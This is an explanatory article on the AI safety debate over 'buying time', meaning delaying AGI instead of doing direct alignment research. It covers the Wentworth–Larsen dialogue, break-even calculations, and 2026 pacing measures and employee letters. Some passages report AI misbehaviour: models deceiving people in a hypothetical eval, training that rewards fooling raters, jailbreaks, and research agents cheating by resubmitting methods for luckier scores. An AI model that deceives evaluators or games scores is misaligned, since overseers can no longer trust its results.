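# Wentworth and Larsen on Buying Time: Alignment Research or Slowing AI

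## The 2022 proposal and the 2023 dialogue

In debates about the safety of artificial intelligence, "buying time" means work whose main benefit is to delay dangerous AI. On 5 November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez posted *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The essay argued that a large share of the people trying to make AI safe should stop working on that problem directly and work on delay instead. A sequel, *Ways to buy time*, followed a week later with a list of projects. In 2023, Thomas Larsen discussed the idea with another researcher, John Wentworth. Akash Wasil moderated the conversation and published the key parts as a transcript.

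They were all concerned with alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Technical alignment research is direct work on that problem, as opposed to outreach, coordination or policy. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, whether or not it makes them safer. The authors feared that capabilities research would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, before anyone knew how to align it. They counted this as an existential risk, or x-risk, a term that covers both human extinction and a permanent loss of human control over the future.

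In this debate, "labs" are the companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People at each lab feel pressure to move faster because a rival might get there first, and this pressure is usually called race dynamics. Evaluations, or evals, are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and a lab may use them to decide whether to release a model.

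In the summer of 2022, Larsen took part in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced mentors. MATS's profile *Thomas Larsen* lists Wentworth as his mentor. Larsen continued that work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment. Wentworth was an independent researcher working on the theory of what makes a system an agent.

Wasil, who posts as Akash, did doctoral research on mental health technology at the University of Pennsylvania before moving into AI, according to TechCongress's profile *Akash Wasil*. Olivia Jimenez, a Columbia graduate, led programmes to build up AI safety research at top American and Indian universities, according to the Center for AI Policy's profile *Olivia Jimenez*. In late 2022 the two were mostly doing organising work. They had just run a one-day strategy retreat with a few people from the labs and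 were about to launch two research contests with prizes of up to $100,000. In *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* they thank Wentworth as an adviser and Larsen for his feedback, so the participants in the dialogue had already worked together.

The proposal's three authors all later went into policy work. Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. Jimenez worked at the British government's AI Security Institute and then joined the Institute for Progress, as its profile *Olivia Jimenez* shows. Wentworth continued to work on theory. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he writes that his research plan has not changed much in years.

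### What the authors asked for

Larsen and colleagues guessed that roughly 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on alignment and about 20% on buying time, and they thought the split should be about even. For community-builders, who mostly recruit new alignment researchers, they wanted the share working on buying time to rise from about 10% to 30%. These figures are rough, and the essay's summary gives ranges for the share on buying time of 40–60% for researchers and 20–40% for community-builders.

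The proposed shift involved few people. Linch, commenting on Akash's copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, had heard an estimate of about 300 alignment researchers worldwide, so 30% of them would be about 90 people.

The 2022 proposal left the best researchers out of the 90. It said that anyone with a fair chance of being exceptional should stay in research, and that six to twelve months of trying is often enough to tell. It argued that everyone else should buy time for those few, because a delay helps the whole field at once.

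The proposal depends on three assumptions. In 2022, the authors expected AGI in 5 to 15 years, or between 2027 and 2037. They thought alignment was hard, because it was unlikely to come about by default and current approaches would probably fail. They also thought existing efforts to buy time fell far short of what one would see in a world on course to survive. The second assumption is especially important to their advice, because if ordinary training were going to produce aligned systems anyway, a delay would mostly postpone the benefits.

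### The theory of change

In activism and charity work, a "theory of change" is the chain of steps between some work and its intended result. The authors claimed that how soon AGI arrives depends largely on how worried lab leaders and researchers are about x-risk, and on whether they have feasible ways to act on that worry. On this theory, the labs will slow down once both the worry and the options are in place. In the sequel, the authors added a third factor, the cost of taking those options.

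They expected the slowdown to come in several ways. Worried labs would do less capabilities research, building fewer ever-larger models and working less on better algorithms. The labs would trust one another enough to agree not to race, and would be slower to release an AGI. They would also publish less, so that one lab's discovery would not speed up all the others. The essay's example is PaLM, a large language model from Google, which ran about 15% faster because of a trick for computing parts of the network in parallel. The essay argues that PaLM would have been that much slower if nobody had published the trick.

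Every link in this chain depends on what people inside a few companies believe. The authors admitted that they knew the technical safety community much better than they knew the people who work on governance, and this shows in how little either post discusses governments. The authors also assume, without arguing for it, that a company will act on its employees' worries.

### The work itself

Most of the projects in *Ways to buy time* aim to make people at the labs worried. The most obvious is direct outreach to the researchers building AGI. The authors thought that some of these researchers had never heard the core arguments, and that others had heard them but disagreed at particular points. The second group needed one-to-one conversations with someone who knew both alignment and the machine-learning world well. The authors warned that bad outreach would make researchers lose respect for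 the safety community.

Many researchers distrust philosophical argument and want experiments, so the authors also asked for papers that demonstrate theoretical worries experimentally. One of their examples was Lauro Langosco's work on goal misgeneralization, which shows how an AI agent can appear to learn one goal while actually learning another.

Catching a real model behaving dangerously would be stronger evidence still. Beth Barnes was leading a project to build evals for dangerous models, and the sequel describes how one might work at a hypothetical lab, Magma, which is about to release a model and calls in the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. ARC's eval reveals, for example, that the model deceives people in certain contexts or has the power to change the world. Magma then postpones the release and works with ARC to improve the model. In the ideal case described in the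 first post, such a finding would be so compelling that several labs would slow down, perhaps by years.

Another group of lab researchers accepted that alignment was a problem but expected some existing method to solve it. For this group, the authors recommended "red-teaming", or attacking a proposal to find where it breaks. A main target was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that rate well. Critics argue that this also rewards answers that fool the rater. The authors said such critiques already existed, but often only in office conversations and in forum posts that nobody with influence at a lab would read.

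Other projects would bring alignment researchers and AGI researchers together. One was to hold coordination events for both groups, as Anthropic had done with a retreat on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Another was to support the labs' own safety and governance teams, whose job is to argue from within against publishing or releasing something dangerous. People could also join those teams, though the authors noted that safety-minded people who go to work at a lab can end up accelerating its capabilities.

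Safety standards come last on the list, and they do the most for the other half of the theory, giving labs something concrete to do. The authors could point to real precedents:

- Conjecture, an alignment start-up, had an internal policy for handling hazardous information and hoped that others would copy it.
- Anthropic had committed itself not to publish capabilities work beyond the state of the art.
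- OpenAI's charter had a clause under which, if another project came close to AGI, OpenAI would stop competing and help.

### Whether "buying time" is one thing

The sequel marks each of its seven kinds of work as technical, non-technical or both. Three are purely technical: the new papers, the demonstrations of failure and the critiques of alignment proposals. The authors thought these three could absorb the most people, while one or two very good teams would be enough for coordination events. The title therefore overstates the break with technical research, since a typical researcher who took the advice in 2022 would have kept writing technical papers for a different reader rather than started lobbying.

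Several readers questioned the label for similar reasons. One commenter on the LessWrong version of Larsen and colleagues' essay said "buying time" was not a very useful category, because evals are mostly a branch of technical alignment work and outreach to slow the labs looks much like outreach to recruit alignment researchers. Under Akash's copy, David Johnston asked why the authors did not call it "persuading AI researchers", since that was the direct aim and delay was only one possible consequence. Jan Kulveit thought the essay seemed to reinvent the fields of AI governance and AI strategy under a new name.

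The commenter TW123 agreed with much of the essay but made a deeper objection. More coordination might lead labs to adopt an alignment method they would otherwise have ignored, and labs that took the risk seriously might spend their own money on safety. The essay treated such effects as side benefits, but TW123 thought they were central. TW123 also disliked describing alignment as a problem that somebody "solves" before a deadline, because there will always be more to do to make a system reliable, and preferred a phrase from the study of complex systems, "improving contributing factors".

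The authors had anticipated some of this. They wrote that they had tried other labels but found them too narrow ("outreach to the ML community" leaves out some governance work), and that in nearly every case most of the benefit was time. They allowed one important exception, which was an eval that stops a lab from releasing a lethal system. Such an eval buys time, but its main benefit may well be preventing the end of the world.

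Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, had set out measures a lab could take if it had to align a powerful AI very soon. The authors estimated only about a 20% chance that each measure would be used if OpenAI or DeepMind built AGI within a few years. If that is right, getting labs to use the methods they already have is worth a great deal, with or without a delay, which supports TW123's argument more than the authors' own.

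The choice of label also affects the percentages. Another LessWrong commenter estimated that, on a definition this broad, close to half of the alignment community was already buying time, because most people on the labs' safety teams help to talk their employers out of releasing unsafe systems. On that count, the field had already reached the even split that the authors wanted, so following their main recommendation would change nothing. The critics have the better argument here. The proposal survives only as a suggestion about how to choose projects, which is that more people should start by asking what would make a lab slow down and work backwards.

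### What Wentworth and Larsen argued about

Wentworth does not use the dialogue to defend technical research against the idea of slowing AI, though the essay's title and his line of work might suggest he would. He had good reason to welcome a delay, because his own timeline left little slack. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he recalled that a year earlier his median guess had put AGI 10 to 15 years away, while he privately expected his research plan to take about eight years, three for the theory and five for getting from theory to practice.

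Wentworth asked Larsen how anyone would buy time effectively, and which specific people should make which specific decisions. The essay had given him the impression of enthusiasts spreading the word about x-risk more or less at random. That is a bit unfair as a summary of the whole list, since so much of it is technical work, but it does fit direct outreach, which the authors had ranked among their three most important kinds of work. Larsen agreed with most of what Wentworth said and conceded that he was probably making some of the mistakes Wentworth described. He still defended a weaker claim, that even indirect influence on the labs' key decisions is worth having because those decisions matter so much.

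The conversation also changed the proposal. Larsen wanted OpenAI to stop publishing capabilities research, but had no list of other decisions for it to make. He wanted the whole company to think better about AGI so that it would act well in a crisis he could not predict. Wentworth restated this as turning a lab into a generally competent organisation that thinks sanely about x-risk and acts on its conclusions. Larsen agreed and said the original essay had not stated this. The goal is far more ambitious than worrying lab staff and giving them a list of options, and Wentworth thought organisations of more than about a hundred people almost never achieve it.

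Wentworth and Larsen spend almost no time on whether a delay is worth having, although gaining one was the whole reason for moving those 90 people. That leaves open how much a month of delay is worth compared with a month of research and, if it is worth a lot, whether the people seeking it should try to persuade a handful of decision-makers or a lab's entire staff. It is also unclear whether a lab, even one full of worried people, can hold back when its rivals are close behind.

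## What a delay is worth compared with research

Delaying AGI by a month gives everyone working on alignment another month. Larsen and colleagues called this the multiplier effect and put it first among their reasons for buying time. A commenter called Emrik wrote it as a formula under Akash's copy of the essay, which the essay itself did not do.

### The break-even delay

Suppose an average alignment researcher has n years left before AGI. By staying in research, this person adds n researcher-years to the field. If the same person spends those years slowing AI instead, and AGI comes m years later as a result, then each of the p people doing alignment research gets m more years. That comes to m × p researcher-years, so slowing AI is the better choice if

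m × p > n

which is the same as asking for a delay longer than n/p.

Linch estimates that there are 300 researchers, and the middle of the authors' range for the time left before AGI is ten years. On those figures, the break-even delay is 10/300 of a year, or about 12 days. One person's decade of work on delaying AGI would be worth more than a decade of research if it postponed AGI by two weeks, which sounds easy.

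Linch thought the delay the formula requires would be far from easy to achieve. Perhaps 30,000 people were advancing AI capabilities. If together they produce ten years of progress, each contributes an average of about 0.12 days, or three hours. Someone of average effect working to slow AI would presumably also delay AGI by about three hours, a hundredth of what the formula requires. Linch concluded that you would have to be about a hundred times better at buying time than at research for switching from research to make sense.

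Emrik replied that the number of people pushing capabilities cancels out, since it hurts both kinds of work equally. Emrik is right about the target, which is 12 days however many such people there are, because their number does not appear in n/p. But that number strongly affects how hard it is to gain the 12 days. Linch pointed out that labs would happily install a cheap alignment fix, whereas persuading people to hold off building AGI gets harder as their number grows.

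The two calculations are therefore consistent. Emrik's gives the delay a person needs to cause (12 days), and Linch's gives the delay an average person would cause (0.12 days). The first is a hundred times the second (30,000 divided by 300), whether AGI is ten years away or one. Emrik and Linch disagree about whether one person can have a hundred times the average effect.

Some people clearly can delay AGI by 12 days. Most of those 30,000 have no say in when a model is trained or released, so someone who builds the eval that stops a release doesn't have to counteract the work of all of them. But the proposal was to move about 90 people, and the 12-day figure applies only to one person leaving a field that otherwise stays the same size. If all 90 leave, the remaining 210 need 14.3 years to do what 300 would have done in ten, so the 90 would together have to delay AGI by 4.3 years to make up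 for the lost research.

### When a few researchers do most of the work

The calculations so far treat all researchers as equal, but the authors thought that a few people produce most of the value in alignment research, and that the best could be worth more than 50 to 100 times the median researcher.

If 3 of the 300 researchers are worth 100 median researchers each and the other 297 are worth one each, the field does 597 median researcher-years of work every year. A median researcher would then have to delay AGI by about 6 days to break even, while one of the top three would have to delay it by about 1.7 years. The advice that exceptional people should stay in research is based on this difference. If the group of 90 are all median researchers, the total delay they need to break even falls from 4.3 years to about 1.8.

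Another commenter guessed that only about 30 of the 300 were pushing the frontier of alignment. If so, the other 270 would give up very little by leaving. The commenter also guessed that 3,000 people were at the frontier of capabilities, so the ratio of capabilities to alignment researchers at the frontier is still 100 to 1.

But influence may be heavy-tailed too. The authors granted this but expected it to be less extreme, because many median MATS participants could write a paper like the one on goal misgeneralization, while few could come up with a new research agenda. They also admitted that good evals and demonstrations might be more heavy-tailed than routine interpretability experiments. This weakens their case, because evals were one of their best hopes for a long delay. If a handful of people cause most of the delay, the median researcher, whom they wanted to move into this work, causes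 much less than the average.

Trying to buy time can also bring AGI closer. In a comment under the essay, habryka argued that telling people how powerful AGI will be mostly makes them want to help build it. By the same multiplier, someone who brings AGI forward by 12 days cancels a colleague's decade of research. Habryka thought that some people around the 70th percentile of talent should perhaps work harder on buying time, but was terrified of a community of 10,000 people all trying it.

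The formula also omits how research builds on earlier research. A good early result makes every later year more productive, including any year that a delay adds. The authors noticed that their plan would reduce alignment research now, so the extra year would start with less to build on.

In a footnote, the authors reported a rough calculation in which one hour of a researcher's time spent on delay yields 1.5 to 5 "quality-adjusted" hours of research. If all hours are equal, this implies that one person's decade of work delays AGI by 18 to 61 days, which is 150 to 500 times Linch's average. Counting later research hours as worth more would lower that estimate. They called several of their assumptions conservative because they had left out the heavier tail in research, and they were already revising the figure. They published the result without the inputs, so it shows little beyond what they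 believed.

### Serial research and end time

Some research has to be done in order because each step needs the result of the one before. In Wentworth's eight-year plan, for example, the theory had to come before the practice. Hiring more people does not shorten such a sequence by much, but a year's delay gives researchers another year to work through it. If serial research is the bottleneck, counting researcher-years therefore undervalues delay.

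Time gained just before AGI, called "end time", is also worth more than time gained earlier. By then the field is larger and understands more, and researchers can see what kind of system they have to align. They also have AI assistants, and Larsen and colleagues thought a year of research with those could be worth 5 to 10 ordinary years. At that rate, the 12-day break-even shrinks to between 1.2 and 2.4 days.

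Only some delays buy end time, such as when an eval stops a lab that is about to release a dangerous model. A policy of publishing less spreads the delay over many years, and the authors accepted that it would not bring the AI assistants or the better view of the final design.

Mau, commenting on LessWrong, thought the phrase "buying time" obscured this difference. Slowing down early mostly gains early time, and if careful labs do it by giving up their lead, they have less of it left to use at the end. Mau preferred standards and agreements that labs set up in advance and that take effect late. This argument seems right for 2022, but it has less force if the end is already close, because any time gained now would then be time near the end. By November 2026 several forecasters thought the end was close. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected that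 in 2027 there would be AI that a company would rather rely on than on the best human researchers.

### What AI assistants did for alignment research in 2026

The claim about 5 to 10 years was a guess about tools that did not exist at the time but are now very good at one part of the job.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could fix misbehaviour in small open models. They chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to what a user already believes) and jailbreaks, in which a user gets a harmful request past the model by disguising it. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for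 about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting from a human idea did not help the agents. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150.

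This somewhat overstates the agents' advantage. The humans could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score, though none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

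For work like this, a factor of 5 to 10 looks too low, if anything, but someone had already decided what to measure. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments and training particular models from conceptual research, which means working out what alignment should aim for and how to measure it. He calls experiments the most obvious fit for current AI.

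Judging which research is worth doing is harder for the models. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. Experienced researchers clearly preferred one proposal in each pair. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in other areas of AI. Across more than 90,000 proposals, AI agents fell well short of human research communities, and experts in blind reviews marked the agents' proposals down most on their chances of success.

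If half of the work needed for alignment goes ten times faster and the other half does not speed up, the whole goes only about 1.8 times faster. The unaided half might gain a little, because handing measurable tasks to AI frees people to build threat models and design new metrics, as frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*. But labs are automating similar measurable tasks in capabilities research, and the 2022 claim was conditional on assistants helping alignment more than capabilities, or on someone buying time once the assistants arrived. Chen and colleagues worry that this condition will not be met. The worst failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so tests of a fix will take much longer than half an hour, and alignment may improve more slowly than capability. The case for end time is therefore strong for problems whose solutions can be scored,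 but weak for conceptual ones.

### How much time real measures buy

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two measures that provide some real numbers for the formula. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause but wants the industry to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage about Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic put it off by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. It mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment.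 Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and be moving on to later stages anyway, and outsiders cannot easily check this.

The other measure was a waiting period. Anthropic promises that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment. Häggström (2026) quotes the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and finds it hopelessly small. Amodei also wants a law imposing such a wait on every frontier company, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days.

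The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model of how quickly AI might take over AI research. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, used it to estimate what these measures would achieve (2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Gould and Bostock ran the same group's model through to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts at almost every task (2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

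| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
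| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

A day of the 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about two days, while a day of the pretraining delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only an hour or two. The pretraining delay happens once, and the rest of Anthropic's research continues during it, so better algorithms accumulate and the next training run can use them all. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this an "algorithmic overhang" and therefore proposes a wait that blocks the use of a new model but not the training of the next one.

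A waiting period applies to every new model, and it slows the loop in which each model helps to build its successor. The effect accumulates, so a 14-day wait delays an early milestone by two weeks and superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström supposed six more generations of models, with no progress during each wait, and got a delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock get less than half of that because researchers keep working during the wait with the last model they were allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

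These estimates all come from one group's model, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland stresses that the figures for the 60–90-day wait are medians of very wide distributions, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

### The break-even sum in late 2026

If the new forecasts are right, much less time is left than in 2022. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows down, about 1.25 years away. On that forecast, the break-even delay for one person is about a day and a half with 300 researchers. The field was already growing in 2022, and with 1,000 researchers the delay would be about 11 hours. Longer forecasts raise these numbers in proportion.

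Linch's objection still holds after the change, because the average person's share of the remaining progress has shrunk just as much, but the effect of a single decision has not shrunk. If a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, it would justify about 24 people working full time on delay until early 2028, even if only 300 researchers benefit. The pretraining delay would justify one or two. Nobody knows how much credit outside persuasion deserves for either delay, and the 37-day estimate depends on the wait continuing until superintelligence, which Anthropic has not promised.

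Jurkovic thinks the short timeline is a reason to go further than the 2022 proposal. He wants most non-technical people in AI safety, and plausibly many technical ones, to work on getting a drastic slowdown or a pause within 6 to 12 months. Some people would stay on alignment in case superintelligence comes soon anyway.

This arithmetic can rank a few weeks of delay against one more researcher, but it doesn't show that either would be enough. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's earlier hope that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two", and find that the current proposals would not buy that much. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years. If solving alignment takes another decade, 37 more days or one more researcher will probably not save anyone.

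It also counts only time, and Anthropic had another purpose for its six-week pretraining delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. The delay illustrates the side benefits that TW123 thought were central. Two or three days would hardly justify it, so if the delay was worth making, it was because of better security and a better-aligned model.

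## Whom to persuade: a few decision-makers or many employees

A handful of people at one company can decide on a six-week delay or a 14-day wait. Wentworth thought anyone who wants such a decision should first ask which specific people need to take which actions, and then go to those people.

Wentworth's example was a start-up selling software to hospitals. A bad plan would be to buy Google ads and banners in medical trade magazines, because nobody has worked out who should see them or what that person should then do. A better plan starts with a list of hospitals. The seller goes through their websites, works out who at each hospital decides on software, and phones that person or finds them at a conference.

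To regulate AI, he would seek out specific people rather than start a political movement: the congressional staff who could write a law, the swing votes and judges who would decide whether it took effect, and the officials who would enforce it. If existing law already gives those officials enough power, they may be the only people worth persuading. At a lab, he would target the people who in practice decide whether a result gets published, who are often not those at the top of the organisation chart. They would need to understand the reasoning well enough to see why holding back is right, not just vaguely agree that x-risk is real.

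Wentworth guessed that 80% of the value lies in identifying these people and decisions and making contact. He objected to broad outreach because he thought it achieves little for the effort, and when Larsen asked how it could do harm, he replied that this was the wrong question. He thought worrying random lab employees was plausibly good on balance, though he was unsure.

### The epsilon fallacy

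Mathematicians use the letter epsilon for a very small quantity. Wentworth's "epsilon fallacy" is the mistake of justifying a tiny improvement without asking what else the same effort could have achieved. He gave it three forms:

- This tiny change is an improvement, so it is good.
- A hundred more changes like this will add up to a big improvement.
- The whole thing is so expensive that even a tiny change saves a lot of money.

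His typical offender is a novice programmer who spends a week making a slow program 0.3% faster. If the program takes an hour to run, that saves 11 seconds. Even if all three excuses are true, the week is badly spent, because a programmer who first measured which parts took the most time might have doubled the speed with much less work, saving half an hour.

Larsen had just used the third form in his defence of indirect influence. The labs' key decisions may well matter as much as he thought, but that does not show that influencing them indirectly is the best use of anyone's time.

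However, the fallacy does not show that broad outreach is the 0.3%. Wentworth had not done the equivalent of timing the program, which would mean tracing how a lab reached a real decision and who influenced it, so his 80% is a guess. A small effect does not prove a fallacy either, since the 12-day break-even delay is itself only 0.33% of ten years. But the break-even formula does not compare different ways of getting a delay, which is the comparison Wentworth wanted.

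### Why Larsen wanted to reach the whole staff

Larsen's first reason was that OpenAI was small. He guessed that it had about a hundred employees, with only a few degrees of separation between a typical engineer and the leadership, so good ideas would spread. Wentworth thought this was a decent argument for talking to all of them. The argument soon weakened as OpenAI grew, to about 770 employees by November 2023 and 10,473 by a LinkedIn count in July 2026. At ten conversations a week, talking to a hundred people would take ten weeks, and talking to 10,473 would take about 20 years.

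Larsen's other reason for persuading many employees was that he could not predict the crisis. He expected it to happen mostly inside the labs, where an outsider would have no access and could not know the right decision. Wentworth thought this had some merit but also found it alarming. If the persuaders cannot name a person or a decision that matters, he argued, they have little reason to think they are talking to the right people, and their recruits may not know what to do either.

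Akash asked for a concrete story in which an average employee's concern made a difference. In Larsen's story, OpenAI and DeepMind are racing to AGI. An ordinary OpenAI employee running evals on a model during training sees it rapidly becoming vastly superhuman, stops the training and takes the graph to the leadership. OpenAI tells DeepMind at once, and both companies stop scaling up. Together they have a lead of perhaps six months over everyone else, and they use that time to solve alignment with roughly human-level AI.

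The story requires that the worried employee be able to stop the run, that the leaders believe the graph, and that a rival believe the leaders. It also fits Wentworth's heuristic, since whoever runs the evals during training is a specific person with a specific decision to make, and an outsider could have listed that job beforehand.

Larsen had the start of such a list. He thought four kinds of decision would matter: how to design and scale up models, whether and how much to coordinate with other labs at crunch time, when to use a model inside the company, and when to release it.

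A commenter on LessWrong made a better case for broad outreach than Larsen had. The commenter argued that decision-makers are busy, hard to reach and wary because so many people try to influence them, and that they may have less freedom to change course than they appear to. Talking to ordinary researchers is good practice for talking to decision-makers, and real friendships make it easier for someone to rethink what their work is for. The commenter valued this "deep orientation" far above single decisions. They would trade five project managers delaying ten publications by six months for one who really understood how hard alignment is, because that person will go on to influence decisions and decision-makers that nobody has thought of yet.

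This answers Larsen's worry about unknown decisions, and it seems right about people who will stay in the field for years. But if only a year or two is left, a specific decision about the next model looks more valuable than a gradual change in someone's views. The commenter's trade also requires the project manager to understand the problem properly, and getting someone to understand it is much harder than getting them concerned.

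### How persuasion can backfire

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on AI alignment, and 2 of them gave an argument he did not find clearly flawed. One argued that AI risk is non-trivially likely, the other that it is speculative but worth investigating. Many of the rest had no good answer to a simple objection: InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, basically did what its users wanted when it was able to, so why would a bigger version be any different?

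Shah estimated that about 50 people in the world could pass. At a pass rate of 2 in 19, nine or ten of the roughly 90 people in the 2022 proposal would pass. The test was small and informal, and Shah was the only judge. One commenter replied that people can do useful research without being able to make the whole case, and could probably learn to make it in one to three months. Shah agreed that this was possible but doubted that most people would try.

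Shah's main worry was that bad arguments can still persuade people. He thought researchers who came to believe in AI risk for the wrong reasons would work on useless solutions, and mass outreach would then rely on a "mass delusion" happening to slow AI down. He liked much of the rest of the list, such as safety standards, but thought people should do that work by joining the labs' own safety and governance teams.

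Habryka was more worried about how campaigning affects the people who do it. He thought that people organising for influence are tempted to exaggerate or lie, which drives away colleagues with high integrity and confuses everyone about what alignment is. He thought young people in particular should not spend their first few years convincing others. Another reader objected that most of the projects in *Ways to buy time* don't involve going around convincing people. Kulveit suspected that anyone the essay could persuade to switch to time-buying work was probably a poor fit for the most powerful kinds of it.

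These objections all apply more strongly to broad outreach, because it needs so many persuaders. But Wentworth's own example of persuasion gone wrong involved one very powerful man, Elon Musk, who was among the first famous people to be convinced of the danger. Musk concluded that the problem was too little access to AGI, and he helped fund a lab that would give its models away, which became OpenAI. Wentworth noted a fairly common view that this did more harm than all the alignment community's other outreach had done good.

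A commenter called the Musk example cherry-picked and asked whether Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has paid for a large part of AI safety research, was a counterexample. The commenter also noted that Musk was convinced by 2014, on much weaker evidence than people had in 2023. Two cases are too few to establish the average effect. But the Musk case does show that targeting decision-makers can make a mistake more consequential, since a random engineer who draws the wrong lesson cannot pay for a new lab. Larsen replied that he preferred to talk to labs because they were already heading for AGI. That approach also carries some risk, since former OpenAI staff who were worried about safety founded Anthropic in 2021 and so gave OpenAI another competitor.

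Wentworth also feared that attention to AI risk would make the US government race to build AGI before China. By 2025 the government was certainly racing. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January, and in July the White House published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race". But arguments about x-risk had not frightened these officials into racing. Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris in February that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. So attention to AI risk looks like a minor cause of the race at most.

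In 2026, concern about x-risk coexisted with rivalry with China at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei wants other ways to restrain China and backs three bills in Congress, but argues that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. That conclusion at least differs from racing as fast as possible.

### Congress and the OpenAI board

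Akash later tried something close to Wentworth's method. In May and June 2023 he held some 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staff, the people Wentworth had suggested for getting a law written. He was new to Washington, so access was evidently not the obstacle. The results are harder to find. At the end of November 2026, Amodei was still setting out what a federal law on frontier AI ought to contain. That does not refute Wentworth, who promised more value per hour, not a law. But his heuristic requires both the right people and a particular action they can take, and no single staff member can pass a bill.

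On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its power to act alone and dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

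An outsider hastily applying Wentworth's heuristic would have tried to persuade the directors, who had the formal power to remove the head of the lab. Their decision to do so lasted less than a week. Wentworth had warned against this mistake, saying that the people nominally in charge often do not control the key decisions. But he expected a small group of employees to hold the real power, and in this case it took nearly all the employees to reverse the decision.

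Larsen was right that ordinary staff matter, but here they used their power to restore the dismissed chief executive. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. People disagree about how much, if at all, the dismissal was about safety. The episode is good evidence that employees can force a decision on a lab, but very weak evidence that they would force it to slow down.

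### Employee pressure in 2026

The biggest public show of concern by lab staff came on 28 July 2026, when 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* that automated AI research might advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

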